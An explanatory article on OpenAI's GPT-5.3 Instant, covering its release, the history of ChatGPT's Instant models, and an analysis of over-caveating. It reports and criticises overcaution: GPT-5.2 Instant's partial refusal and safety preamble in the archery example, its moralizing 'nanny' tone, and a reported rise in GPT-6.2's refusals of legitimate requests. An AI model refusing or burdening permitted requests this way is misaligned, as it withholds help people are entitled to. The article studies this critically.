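# GPT-5.3 Instant, the ChatGPT default model OpenAI released in March 2026

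## What OpenAI released on 3 March 2026

On 3 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, which replaced GPT-5.2 Instant as the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Like the rest of the GPT series, it was a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to write replies to what people type. GPT-5.5 Instant became the default on 5 May, though paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three more months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

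OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), is mostly about how soon the model gets to the answer and how much warning and reassurance a user has to read first. It also covers accuracy and writing. OpenAI did not claim that the model could solve harder problems than the one before it, which is unusual for a release with a new version number.

### Why the default matters

ChatGPT users can pick a model from a menu. In the spring of 2026, the menu had three main entries for paying users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* describe them as Instant for everyday questions, Thinking for more complex tasks and Pro for the most advanced reasoning. The default model answers when the user has not chosen one.

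More than nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing, going by figures OpenAI published four days before the release. Its post *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week, with more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users. Free users got the Instant model by default. For a while ChatGPT had automatically sent some of their harder questions to a slower reasoning model, but OpenAI ended that for free users and subscribers to Go, its low-cost plan, according to a release note of 11 December 2025 quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. After that, anyone on those plans who wanted a reasoning model had to select it by hand.

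Few people seem to use reasoning models. The Decoder cites figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showing that use rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan.

For most ChatGPT users, a modest update to the default can matter more than a much stronger model that they would have to pay for or seek out. A new default reaches hundreds of millions of people without any action on their part, and they may not know that anything changed. The Next Web (2026) made a similar point the day after the release, describing it as an update to the model that handles most everyday queries rather than a new frontier model (the industry's term for the most capable systems).

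### Five terms

A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request. OpenAI wants the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help hurting another person. The complaint behind this release was that the model also refused questions it could have answered safely.

A caveat is a warning, disclaimer or limit that the model adds to an answer. If someone asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take, the number of milligrams is the answer and "check with a doctor if you have kidney problems" is a useful caveat. A user who gets too many caveats may have to scroll to find the answer, but still gets it, unlike a user who gets a refusal.

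A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case with a date and a judge. The term covers only confident errors, so a model that says it does not know is not hallucinating.

Post-training shapes how a model behaves, after a much longer stage of training in which the model learns language and facts by predicting text. In post-training, the developer uses example replies, ratings of replies and automatic rewards to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. Habits such as refusing, warning or consoling depend heavily on this stage.

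Finally, a system card is the document in which OpenAI reports a model's safety tests at release.

### What OpenAI said it had improved

OpenAI first claimed that GPT-5.3 Instant would make fewer unnecessary refusals and moralize less before answering. Users had told the company that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused harmless questions and could sound preachy on sensitive topics. OpenAI published both models' replies to a user who wanted trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. The older model began with what it could not help with, while the newer one agreed to help and asked about the bow, the arrow and the distance.

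The second was about answers that draw on the web. According to OpenAI, the previous model relied too heavily on search results and could return long lists of links or loosely connected facts. The new one was supposed to combine search results with its existing knowledge and put the important part first. OpenAI's example was a question about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball off-season. GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which OpenAI says was from the previous off-season. GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker's with the Los Angeles Dodgers.

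OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 Instant's tone could come across as "cringe", meaning overbearing or too ready to assume things about what the user wanted or felt. The company promised fewer pronouncements and fewer lines like "Stop. Take a breath." It also said it was trying to keep ChatGPT's personality steadier between updates, so that the model would still feel familiar after an upgrade. Users could still adjust its warmth and enthusiasm in the settings.

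OpenAI gave numbers only for its accuracy claim. On two internal tests, it measured between 9.6% and 26.8% fewer hallucinations than with earlier models, depending on the test and on whether the model could search the web.

OpenAI also called the model a stronger partner for fiction and other expressive prose, and published two short poems about a Philadelphia mailman on his last round before retirement. In its own subjective assessment of its models' work, OpenAI judged the newer poem more specific and better controlled, with an ending that does not explain the emotion.

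OpenAI described tone, relevance and conversational flow as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Two models can get the same score on a medical exam even if one of them starts every reply by lecturing the user, because the lecturing isn't scored. The Next Web likewise notes that a model with good academic scores can still be awkward or long-winded in ordinary conversation.

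The announcement gives no refusal rates before and after, and no count of caveats. For refusals, tone and writing, it gives one prompt each, chosen by OpenAI, with one reply from each model. These examples show that the two models can differ in the way OpenAI describes, but not how often they do. A language model usually words its reply differently each time it gets the same prompt, so even these comparisons might have come out differently on another try. OpenAI may well have measured these differences internally, but it did not publish the results.

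### The limits OpenAI admitted

The announcement ends with a short list of limitations. One is that ChatGPT's replies in some languages other than English, including Japanese and Korean, "can sound stilted or overly literal". OpenAI described this as work in progress and gave no date for a fix. The gap matters because natural conversation was the release's main selling point, and Japanese and Korean speakers got the same new default as everyone else. All of the example conversations in the announcement are in English.

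The other limitation is tone. OpenAI expected the new model to feel smoother, but said it would keep monitoring feedback and give users more ways to customize replies. It had presented tone as one of the model's improvements, so it seems to be admitting that it was not sure everyone would like the change.

### Who got it, and when

OpenAI said the model was available to all ChatGPT users from the day of the announcement, but the switch probably took a few days. TechInformed, citing OpenAI's Help Center, reported that GPT-5.3 Instant was the default for logged-in users and would reach accounts over the next few days. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Pro* (2026), a guide for business customers dated 5 March, lists only paid and institutional plans and says other tiers would follow shortly.

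Users on the default setting did not always get their replies from GPT-5.3 Instant. TechInformed reports that an Auto setting could switch between it and GPT-5.2 Thinking depending on the task. Users who reached their usage limit were moved to a smaller fallback model. According to OpenAI's release notes, this was GPT-5 Instant Mini, from an older generation, until GPT-5.3 Instant Mini replaced it on 9 April. Someone who complained in March about a clumsy ChatGPT answer may therefore have been complaining about a different model.

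The general release had an exception for Enterprise and Edu workspaces, the versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to companies and universities. There the model was off by default, and an administrator had to switch it on with a control called Early Model Access. Leaving the control off seems to have only delayed access. OpenAI explains in its guide for business customers that members of workspaces with the control off typically wait about seven days after a launch before new models appear in their menu. This fits the release notes, which record that OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March, eight days after the launch, and that old conversations with GPT-5.1 Instant continued on GPT-5.3 Instant.

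Software developers could use the model as well, through OpenAI's API, the interface by which other programs send requests to a model. Its name there was gpt-5.3-chat-latest. The specifications in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Chat* measure text in tokens, which are chunks of text a little shorter than an average English word:

- The model could take into account 128,000 tokens at once and write up to 16,384 in one reply.
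- It accepted text and images and produced text only.
- It cost $1.75 per million tokens of input and $14 per million tokens of output.
- Its knowledge stopped at 31 August 2025, half a year before the release, so for anything more recent it depended on web search or on what the user supplied.

The name gpt-5.3-chat-latest referred to whichever version of GPT-5.3 Instant ChatGPT was using at the time, and OpenAI listed no dated version that would stay fixed. Two people who tested it a month apart to check OpenAI's claims may therefore have tested slightly different models without knowing it.

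OpenAI kept GPT-5.2 Instant available to paid users under a heading for legacy models, and announced that it would retire the model on 3 June 2026. Free users had no grace period. The retirement may have come a little later than planned. The 12 June entry in *ChatGPT Web* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to OpenAI's products, includes the release note that declares the GPT-5.2 models retired. ChatGPT still has an Instant setting, but it now uses newer models. According to OpenAI's current guide, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, it runs on GPT-6 Sol, or on GPT-5.6 Luna for free and Go users.

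### What OpenAI tested, and what it left out

OpenAI published a system card alongside the model. The web version of the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) is dated 2 March and says that its test results are for the version shipped on 26 February, five days before the announcement. A PDF edition dated 3 March lacks that sentence. OpenAI does not say who received the February version, but it says it reviewed safety during "online experimentation". That normally means a trial on live traffic, so some users had probably used the model before it was announced. In the same passage as the February date, OpenAI says that it is "continually iterating" on its models, so the card's scores may not hold exactly for the model people were using in April.

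OpenAI published no account of how it trained the model to behave differently. The card's section on data and training begins by likening the model to OpenAI's others and would fit nearly any of them. It lists broad sources of data: the public internet, material from partners, and whatever users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It adds that OpenAI filters out some personal information and uses automatic classifiers to keep out harmful content. It doesn't mention refusals, caveats or tone. OpenAI comes closest to an explanation in the announcement, where it writes that the model "directly reflects user feedback", but it doesn't describe how it incorporated that feedback.

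OpenAI might have changed the tone by writing new example replies that go straight to the point, asking its raters to mark down preachy openings, or altering the automatic rewards. Some of the change could also have come without any training, from a new system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before every conversation). These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside.

On OpenAI's tests for disallowed content, the new model did slightly worse on average than GPT-5.2 Instant. The missing account matters most here, because OpenAI has not said whether the change that removed the disclaimers also caused the drop.

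## What an Instant model is and how the line developed

An Instant model does little or no reasoning before it answers. Reasoning here means writing out intermediate steps, most of which the user never sees, before writing the reply. On a hard maths problem, these steps let the model try one approach, find an error and switch to another. The steps consist of tokens like any other text, so generating a long chain of them takes time and computing power. Simple requests, such as finding a synonym for "happy", don't benefit from the extra time.

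A Thinking model reasons for longer. Pro is for questions where the user would rather wait than risk a worse answer, and it doesn't require a different model. For example, o3-pro, released in June 2025, used the same underlying model as OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but spent longer on each question, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI recommended it where a wait of a few minutes was worthwhile.

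Cost is the other reason for having a fast tier. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3 Instant to improve ChatGPT's most-used model* (2026) explains that using a large reasoning model for every query would make a service of ChatGPT's size much more expensive to run, but gives no figure for the saving. Thurrott's *OpenAI Starts Rolling Out New GPT-5.5 Instant Model and Memory Sources* also cites efficiency, along with low latency (a short delay before the reply), as the reason ChatGPT uses Instant models by default. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so OpenAI has a motive to keep the cost of their replies low.

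### Automatic switching

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to spare users from choosing between fast models and reasoning models. It described the new ChatGPT as "a single auto-switching system", in which software called a router analyzed each message and sent it to one kind of model or the other. Paying users could also select GPT-5 Thinking themselves.

For a time, OpenAI's router sent the sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models, as it did with difficult requests. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress better and began sending those conversations to it instead. OpenAI explained that GPT-5 Instant now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on such questions and could respond sooner.

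OpenAI later withdrew automatic switching in stages. Free and Go users lost it in December 2025. Plus and Pro users kept it as an optional setting until 14 September 2026, when OpenAI ended it except for switches made for safety, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. On Plus and Pro, asking an Instant chat to "think harder" no longer moves it to a higher thinking level, according to OpenAI's help pages. ChatGPT Business still has a setting that lets Instant do extra thinking automatically.

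GPT-5.3 Instant was the default between those two withdrawals. In April 2026, a difficult question might go to a Thinking model if a Plus subscriber with switching turned on asked it, but not if a free user did.

### A tier, not a technique

GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, used what OpenAI called "light adaptive reasoning" on tougher questions, although the name "Instant" suggests a model that doesn't reason at all.

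GPT-5.5 Instant, which replaced GPT-5.3 Instant, is harder to classify because it has an adjustable reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it replies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), ChatGPT runs the model at low effort. OpenAI also tested it at a much higher effort, "xhigh", to find out how dangerous it could be. At that setting, its cybersecurity results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had released two months earlier for difficult professional work. GPT-5.5 Thinking did much better than both, mainly because GPT-5.5 Instant did poorly on long tasks.

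So the same model could be quick or slow, and it counted as Instant because of the setting OpenAI chose. "Instant" is best understood as a promise of fast replies to everyday questions, by whatever means OpenAI currently uses. OpenAI comes close to saying this in its guide for Enterprise and Edu customers, where it notes that the model underlying Instant can change as newer ones arrive.

This makes it harder to compare Instant models. OpenAI's release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant don't mention reasoning. If GPT-5.5 Instant reasoned more before answering, some of its advantage could come from the extra reasoning rather than better training.

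### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI changed the model behind Instant four times in the nine months after GPT-5's release. The developer version of GPT-5 has the date 7 August 2025 in its name. GPT-5.1 Instant followed on 12 November, with a warmer and more conversational tone. GPT-5.2 Instant replaced it as the default on 11 December. OpenAI said the new model kept the warmer tone and was better at how-to questions, technical writing and translation.

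OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.2 Instant twice before replacing it. On 22 January 2026, it changed the system prompt to make the default personality more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. On 10 February, three weeks before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, it updated the model again, promising replies that were "more measured and grounded in tone" and that more reliably put the most important information first.

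OpenAI had therefore already tried twice that winter to fix the tone of the model it criticized in March as preachy and "cringe." The January change shows that OpenAI sometimes alters ChatGPT's manner through the system prompt, which makes it more plausible that a new prompt accounted for part of the difference in March. Both models' knowledge stops in August 2025, which would be consistent with OpenAI having put the same underlying model through a new round of post-training, though the company has not confirmed this.

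The number 5.3 is a poor guide to how the model relates to others released around the same time. OpenAI had already used it on 5 February for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It released GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March, two days after GPT-5.3 Instant, and later confirmed that no GPT-5.4 Instant exists. For two months, the ChatGPT menu offered a 5.3 model for quick answers and a 5.4 model for harder questions.

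OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT's fast models and features during those two months. On 16 March, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce closing lines that tease more content. On 9 April, it introduced GPT-5.3 Instant Mini, a new fallback model that it described as more natural in conversation than the old one. On 22 April, it added Fast answers, a feature that responds even faster to common factual questions when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. The feature doesn't use past chats, and users can turn it off.

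### GPT-5.5 Instant and what followed

GPT-5.3 Instant was the default for nine weeks, until GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it on 5 May 2026. In the launch post, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promised better accuracy, more concise answers, a more natural tone and better use of what the user had already told ChatGPT.

In June, OpenAI reorganized the menu for Plus and Pro users. Instant kept its name, but Thinking became a series of levels called Medium, High and, for Pro subscribers, Extra High. GPT-5.6, a family of three models, followed in July. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Luna as the one designed for speed and Terra as a balance between speed and power. Free and Go users still got the older default in ordinary chats then.

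The separate Instant model disappeared for Plus and Pro users on 6 August. OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that Sol would now produce both their Instant replies and those that needed longer reasoning, with a slider to set how much it thought. OpenAI wanted higher settings to feel like the same model taking more time, with no change in tone or style.

That week, Free and Go users got GPT-5.6 Luna as their default model and a Think button for harder questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* objected that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was still a step up from GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free default. The Decoder accepted this, and both claims are correct.

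GPT-6 reached ordinary chats on 7 October. For paying users, GPT-6 Sol covers everything from Instant to Extra High, while Pro uses GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 can begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools and add findings as they come in, so even the wait before the first words is no longer a reliable sign of how much reasoning goes into a reply.

OpenAI's current guide lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for free and Go users, but OpenAI announced their move to GPT-6 Luna in its release note of 7 October. The guide is probably out of date on this point, because OpenAI announced a further change to free users' GPT-6 on 29 October, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects such announcements.

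The newest model behind Instant is GPT-6.2, which began reaching paying users on 23 November. *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026) describes it as a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for conversation. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of GPT-5.6 consider its replacement inferior.

| Model behind Instant | Became the default | Left ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant | August 2025 | 13 February 2026 |
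| GPT-5.1 Instant | 12 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 11 December 2025 | 12 June 2026 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 March 2026 | Due about 5 August 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Plus and Pro) | 6 August 2026 | Due 23 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Free and Go) | August 2026 | No date found in OpenAI's notes |
| GPT-6 Sol (paid plans) | 7 October 2026 | Still available |
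| GPT-6 Luna (Free and Go) | 8 October 2026 | Still available |
| GPT-6.2 (paid plans) | 23 November 2026 | Still available |

### When GPT-5.3 Instant was retired

GPT-5.3 Instant probably left ChatGPT in early August 2026, when paying users' three extra months of access ended. OpenAI wrote in June that models generally stay available for 90 days after a successor appears. The timing isn't exact, since GPT-5.2 Instant left nine days after its announced removal date. OpenAI's release notes up to the end of October don't mention the removal of GPT-5.3 Instant, but the company's current guide to ChatGPT's models doesn't list it.

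On 8 May, three days after the new default arrived, OpenAI told developers that gpt-5.3-chat-latest would shut down on 10 August. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired and retiring models, recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. By November, the model was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the shutdown having gone ahead. Because OpenAI never offered a dated version of the model, nobody can now rerun the company's March comparisons through the standard API.

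### The aims that kept coming back

OpenAI sold GPT-5.3 Instant as the model that gets to the point. It has made much the same promise about nearly every default since:

- On 5 May, it said that GPT-5.5 Instant was more direct, asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and used less formatting and fewer emojis.
- On 28 May, it updated that model to give fewer replies that were too long or too full of bullet points.
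- On 24 June, it updated it again, with less templated formatting and "better restraint".
- On 6 August, it promised that GPT-5.6 Sol would give more direct answers with tighter formatting and less unhelpful detail.
- On 29 October, it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free and Go users.

In an example from OpenAI's August announcement, a user asks whether they can cycle from San Francisco's Mission district to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant, which was supposed to give tighter answers than GPT-5.3 Instant, replies "Probably yes", then covers rain, wind and temperature in bullet points. It adds a caveat about coastal mist and a warning about dangerous surf. GPT-5.6 Sol's reply is less than half as long. It says the rider should stay dry, mentions the headwind and recommends a light layer.

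Sol's reply also leaves out the surf warning, which is reasonable for someone who is only cycling there but less so for someone who plans to swim. It ends with an offer to watch the forecast and the question "Want me to?", although OpenAI had been trying to reduce unnecessary follow-up questions since May.

OpenAI published the average length of each Instant model's answers on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. The average fell about 20%, from 2,145 characters with GPT-5.2 Instant to 1,724 with GPT-5.3 Instant, then rose to 1,922 with GPT-5.5 Instant. On a version of the test built around clinicians' work, the average fell from 2,872 to 2,285, then rose most of the way back to 2,775 with GPT-5.5 Instant.

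GPT-5.3 Instant gave shorter answers, at least on health questions. OpenAI tested the latest version of each older model, so part of the reduction may come from the March update rather than the original release. The shorter answers may also have left out things worth saying, since GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher on both tests even after OpenAI adjusted the scores for length.

Each new model can bring back habits that OpenAI had trained out of the last one, and OpenAI's priorities have changed, so the repeated promises don't necessarily mean that GPT-5.3 Instant failed. The March release was largely about reducing refusals, caveats and moralizing. The later announcements are mostly about length, layout and follow-up questions, which suggests that OpenAI either thought the earlier problems were under control or had stopped advertising progress on them.

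GPT-6.2 gives some reason to doubt that these problems were permanently solved. According to Schock, OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 refuses legitimate requests slightly more often. Schock's article is labeled as AI-assisted, so this detail deserves some caution. If it is right, over-refusal was increasing again less than nine months after OpenAI released a model meant to reduce it.

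## What over-caveating is

Over-caveating means adding caveats that the request doesn't call for. A model often does this because it treats the user as someone who might mean harm, though it may also treat the user as careless or ignorant. Over-refusal is a separate fault, in which the model declines a request it could have answered safely.

Spotting a caveat in a reply is easier than deciding whether the request called for one. A workable test is to delete the caveat and ask whether someone asking in good faith could make a worse decision without it. In an answer about replacing a light fitting, "turn off the power first" should stay, because a reader who didn't know to do that could get a shock. "Electricity is dangerous, so please act responsibly" can go, because it doesn't tell the reader to do anything specific.

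### How it differs from other kinds of caution

If someone asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife, an over-caveated reply might open with "Knives can cause serious injury, so please use this information responsibly" and then answer the question in full. People tend to confuse over-caveating with five other ways a cautious model could respond.

| Kind of caution | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
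| Full refusal | Declines the whole request | "I can't help with sharpening blades." |
| Partial refusal | Answers some of the request and declines the rest | "I can explain how whetstones work, but not what angle to use." |
| Safety preamble | Opens with what it won't help with | "Before we start, I can't help anyone use a knife as a weapon." |
| Moral lecture | Tells the user how to behave or what to value | "We should all reflect on the harm that blades do." |
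| Epistemic hedge | Admits that the answer may be wrong | "I think the maker recommends 15 degrees, but I'm not certain." |

A user can skip a pointless warning, but a full or partial refusal leaves out all or part of the answer.

Safety preambles overlap with over-caveating. Suppose a user asks how to sharpen a knife, and the model begins by saying it won't help with weapons. If it then explains sharpening in full, the preamble is an unnecessary caveat. If it leaves out the sharpening angle, the preamble is part of a partial refusal. A moral lecture can accompany either an answer or a refusal, but it is about the user's conduct or values, while a caveat is usually about a risk or limit.

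Epistemic hedges are the most important to keep separate from other caveats because they express uncertainty about whether the answer is true. Removing one makes a reply sound more confident without making it more accurate. If OpenAI trained a model to drop everything that looks like a disclaimer, the training could remove honest statements like "I'm not certain" along with the nagging.

News coverage of the release blurred some of these distinctions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less 'cringe' with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) used "over-caveating" to mean unnecessary refusals as well as disclaimers. OpenAI encouraged this by discussing both under one heading in its announcement. Claims about each need separate evidence, because a model could refuse less often and still attach a warning to every answer.

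### The archery example

In the archery request that OpenAI chose as its illustration, the user doesn't mention a target, a person or any reason for asking.

GPT-5.2 Instant's reply is long and mixes several kinds of caution with some good physics. Its main parts, in order, are these:

| What GPT-5.2 Instant wrote | What kind of text it is |
|---|---|
| It can help with "the physics and the math" | Agreement to help |
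| It can't help with calculations for accurately hitting a real target at long range | Partial refusal, placed up front as a safety preamble |
| Such work could make a weapon more effective | Caveat that treats the user as a possible attacker |
| It can do examples with fictional numbers, or numbers not tied to a real bow | Partial refusal worded as an offer |
| Drag, meaning air resistance, dominates the flight of an arrow over very long distances | Useful physics |
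| Formulas for range, height, flight time and drag | Useful physics |
| The user should "stay on the safe side" by choosing general education, a story or a simulation | Caveat, and a limit on further help |
| It will leave out "targetable specifics" | Partial refusal |
| Is this for a game, a story, learning physics or real archery? | Question about purpose |

The user has to read nearly 200 words before the first formula. The closing request for the user to explain themselves is also odd, because GPT-5.2 Instant offers "a safe version" either way, which implies that the explanation won't change much.

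GPT-5.3 Instant asks only for details that affect the calculation, such as the arrow's speed and mass, the target distance and the wind. It then works through an example using the textbook formula for range without air resistance, *R* = *v*² sin(2*θ*)/*g*, where *v* is the launch speed, *θ* the launch angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. The range is greatest at 45 degrees, where sin(2*θ*) equals 1 and the formula reduces to *v*²/*g*. For an arrow leaving the bow at 300 feet per second, or about 91 meters per second, the maximum range is roughly 845 meters.

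GPT-5.3 Instant's answer adds that real arrows typically reach only 200 to 350 meters with drag. Its own figures imply that air resistance removes more than half of the range, so the older model's emphasis on drag was justified. GPT-5.2 Instant's answer also explains drag better. It gives the equation for the force, notes that the equations of motion usually need a numerical solution, and explains that a heavier arrow with a smaller effective area slows down less. GPT-5.3 Instant's answer mostly offers to include drag later.

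The newer reply isn't especially short either, with more than 100 words before its first formula, but nearly all of those words are about bows, distances and conditions. It also includes a question about whether the scenario is realistic or fictional, but the help doesn't depend on the answer.

OpenAI says GPT-5.2 Instant "eventually answers the question" after a lengthy preamble. This is a little generous, because the model explicitly declined to help anyone hit a real target. Strictly speaking, the example shows both over-refusal and over-caveating, and part of the improvement is that GPT-5.3 Instant offers help that GPT-5.2 Instant withheld.

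The refusal would also have protected very little. GPT-5.2 Instant offered to do calculations only with numbers not tied to a real bow, but it then printed the range formula and invited the user to supply an initial speed "(or a made-up one)", so anyone with a real bow could have put in the real speed.

### The "nanny" video

Over-caveating is OpenAI's name for overcautious behavior in its models. According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's new GPT-5.3 Instant*, a researcher explains in OpenAI's announcement video on the subject that people had noticed the models could seem like "a bit of a nanny".

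The researcher also said that OpenAI had not loosened its safety controls and that the model had simply become better at understanding the context of a question. But Sherwood News wrote that OpenAI seemed to be retreating from its cautious guardrails and allowing a more permissive chatbot.

Both descriptions can be right, depending on what counts as a safety control. If the term means OpenAI's rules and the filters around the model, the researcher's account is plausible, since OpenAI describes its overall approach to safety in the system card as "largely the same" as for GPT-5.2 Instant. But when asked about archery, the newer model offers something the older one declined to provide, which most people would call "more permissive".

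A model that understands context better can still give harmful replies. The archery request gives no sign of bad intent, so a model that reads it fairly will help, even in the rare case where the person means harm and doesn't say so. The researcher's statement is about what OpenAI changed, and only safety tests can show how the change affected harmful replies.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec says

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, nearly eight months after the release of GPT-5.3 Instant, so it can't have guided that model's training. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it now organizes the guidance by five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care.

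OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) includes the default "Assume best intentions from the user or developer". The current version of the Model Spec relies more on evidence about what the person wants. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions. This is close to the researcher's explanation in the video. OpenAI still lists harmful instructions from users among the risks and expects models to respect firm safety boundaries, so the trust isn't unconditional.

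OpenAI has discouraged moralizing from the beginning. One default in the 2024 Model Spec was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, on the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that models should avoid steering users with an agenda. In the current version, it warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is replacing that person's judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

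OpenAI still wants models to speak up about some bad ideas. In its example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, takes OpenAI's position to be that a model should warn people when they are being foolish and then let them go ahead. Under that reading, a model can give one relevant warning but shouldn't lecture or keep pressing the point.

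OpenAI's guidance gives hedging more support. "Express uncertainty" was another of the 2024 defaults, and Newsroom America reports that honesty in the current version includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A model that dropped its hedges to sound more direct would therefore go against this guidance.

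The October revision also removed most of the detailed instructions on style. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, explains that style is now supposed to depend more on users' preferences. That makes sense for caveats, because a nurse and a worried parent may want different amounts of warning with the same answer. Users already had some say under the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described many of its defaults as helpful in many cases but not for everyone, and let users or developers override them.

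All of this describes the behavior OpenAI is aiming for. The company admits, in a line Cornelißen quotes, that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### The case against unnecessary caveats

OpenAI's complaints about its older model imply a short argument:

1. Most people who ask questions like the archery one mean no harm.
2. The caveat protects nobody.
3. The caveat has a cost.

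If all three are true, the model should leave the caveat out.

A disclaimer wouldn't stop a ChatGPT user who wanted to hurt somebody. They can scroll past "please use this responsibly" and answer "it's for a novel" when asked about their purpose. Most users are harmless, but ChatGPT has 900 million a week, so if only one in a million wanted to hurt somebody, that would still be 900 people every week. That is a good reason to refuse truly dangerous requests or put filters around the model, but not to attach warnings to answers the model is going to give anyway.

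The claim that caveats protect nobody is easier to dispute, because people also get hurt by accident. Someone who asks how to clean a bathroom may not know that mixing bleach with ammonia produces a toxic gas. A warning protects them and anyone else in the house.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the bleach warning was never an unnecessary caveat, since deleting it could lead to a worse decision. That is correct, but it comes close to making the premise true by definition, because "over-caveating" would then cover only warnings that help nobody. The disagreement is over which warnings those are, and a model has to decide this without knowing what the user already knows. A teenager cleaning a bathroom for the first time might learn something from the bleach warning that a professional cleaner already knows.

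A caveat might also protect OpenAI by showing that the company warned people before something went wrong. This would help the company, not the user, and OpenAI could get much of the same protection from a standing notice in the app instead of repeating the warning in every conversation.

An unnecessary caveat takes only a couple of seconds to read, but people who use ChatGPT every day may read the same sort of sentence thousands of times. Worse, they may learn to skip all warnings, including useful ones such as those about bleach. It is also insulting to be treated as a suspect after asking about archery. SiliconANGLE reported that a growing number of users had complained about ChatGPT sounding "stiff" and overbearing.

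Caveats also cost OpenAI money. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that shorter replies save the company money because they use fewer tokens. OpenAI saves as much by cutting a useful warning as by cutting a useless one, which is a reason to be wary of its judgment about which caveats are unnecessary.

Even if the argument is right about most caveats, leaving out a needed warning is worse than including an unneeded one, because it can occasionally put someone in hospital rather than waste a few seconds. When it's unclear whether a warning is needed and the possible injury is serious, the model should probably include one. It can still waste less of the user's time by keeping the warning short and specific, and by putting it after the answer unless the user needs to read it first.

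So the argument works well against vague appeals to responsibility and text that implies the user may have bad intentions, but much less well against warnings that contain a fact the user may not know.

### Two hard cases

A user might ask how much acetaminophen (paracetamol) an adult can take in a day. The usual maximum for a healthy adult is 4 grams in 24 hours. The model could add that many cold and flu remedies contain the same drug. Without that caveat, someone with a cold could unknowingly take a double dose, and too much acetaminophen can destroy the liver. The model should keep that caveat, but it can leave out "I'm not a doctor, and you should always use medicines responsibly."

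Warnings that apply to only a few people are harder to decide about. The safe limit can be lower for someone who has liver disease or drinks heavily. Most users don't need to be told this, but those who do may not know to ask, so under the deletion test the warning should stay. The same reasoning could apply to dozens of conditions and other drugs, though, and a model that listed them all would make the dose hard to find. It has to choose a few, based on how likely each problem is and how much harm it could do.

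The case also shows that a model can over-caveat without suspecting the user of bad intent, such as planning a poisoning. When it pads its answer with advice to "use medicines responsibly", it treats the user as someone who wouldn't otherwise think to be careful.

If the user has just written that they no longer want to live, the model should offer support. Giving a maximum dose with a warning would be a bad reply, however well the model worded the warning.

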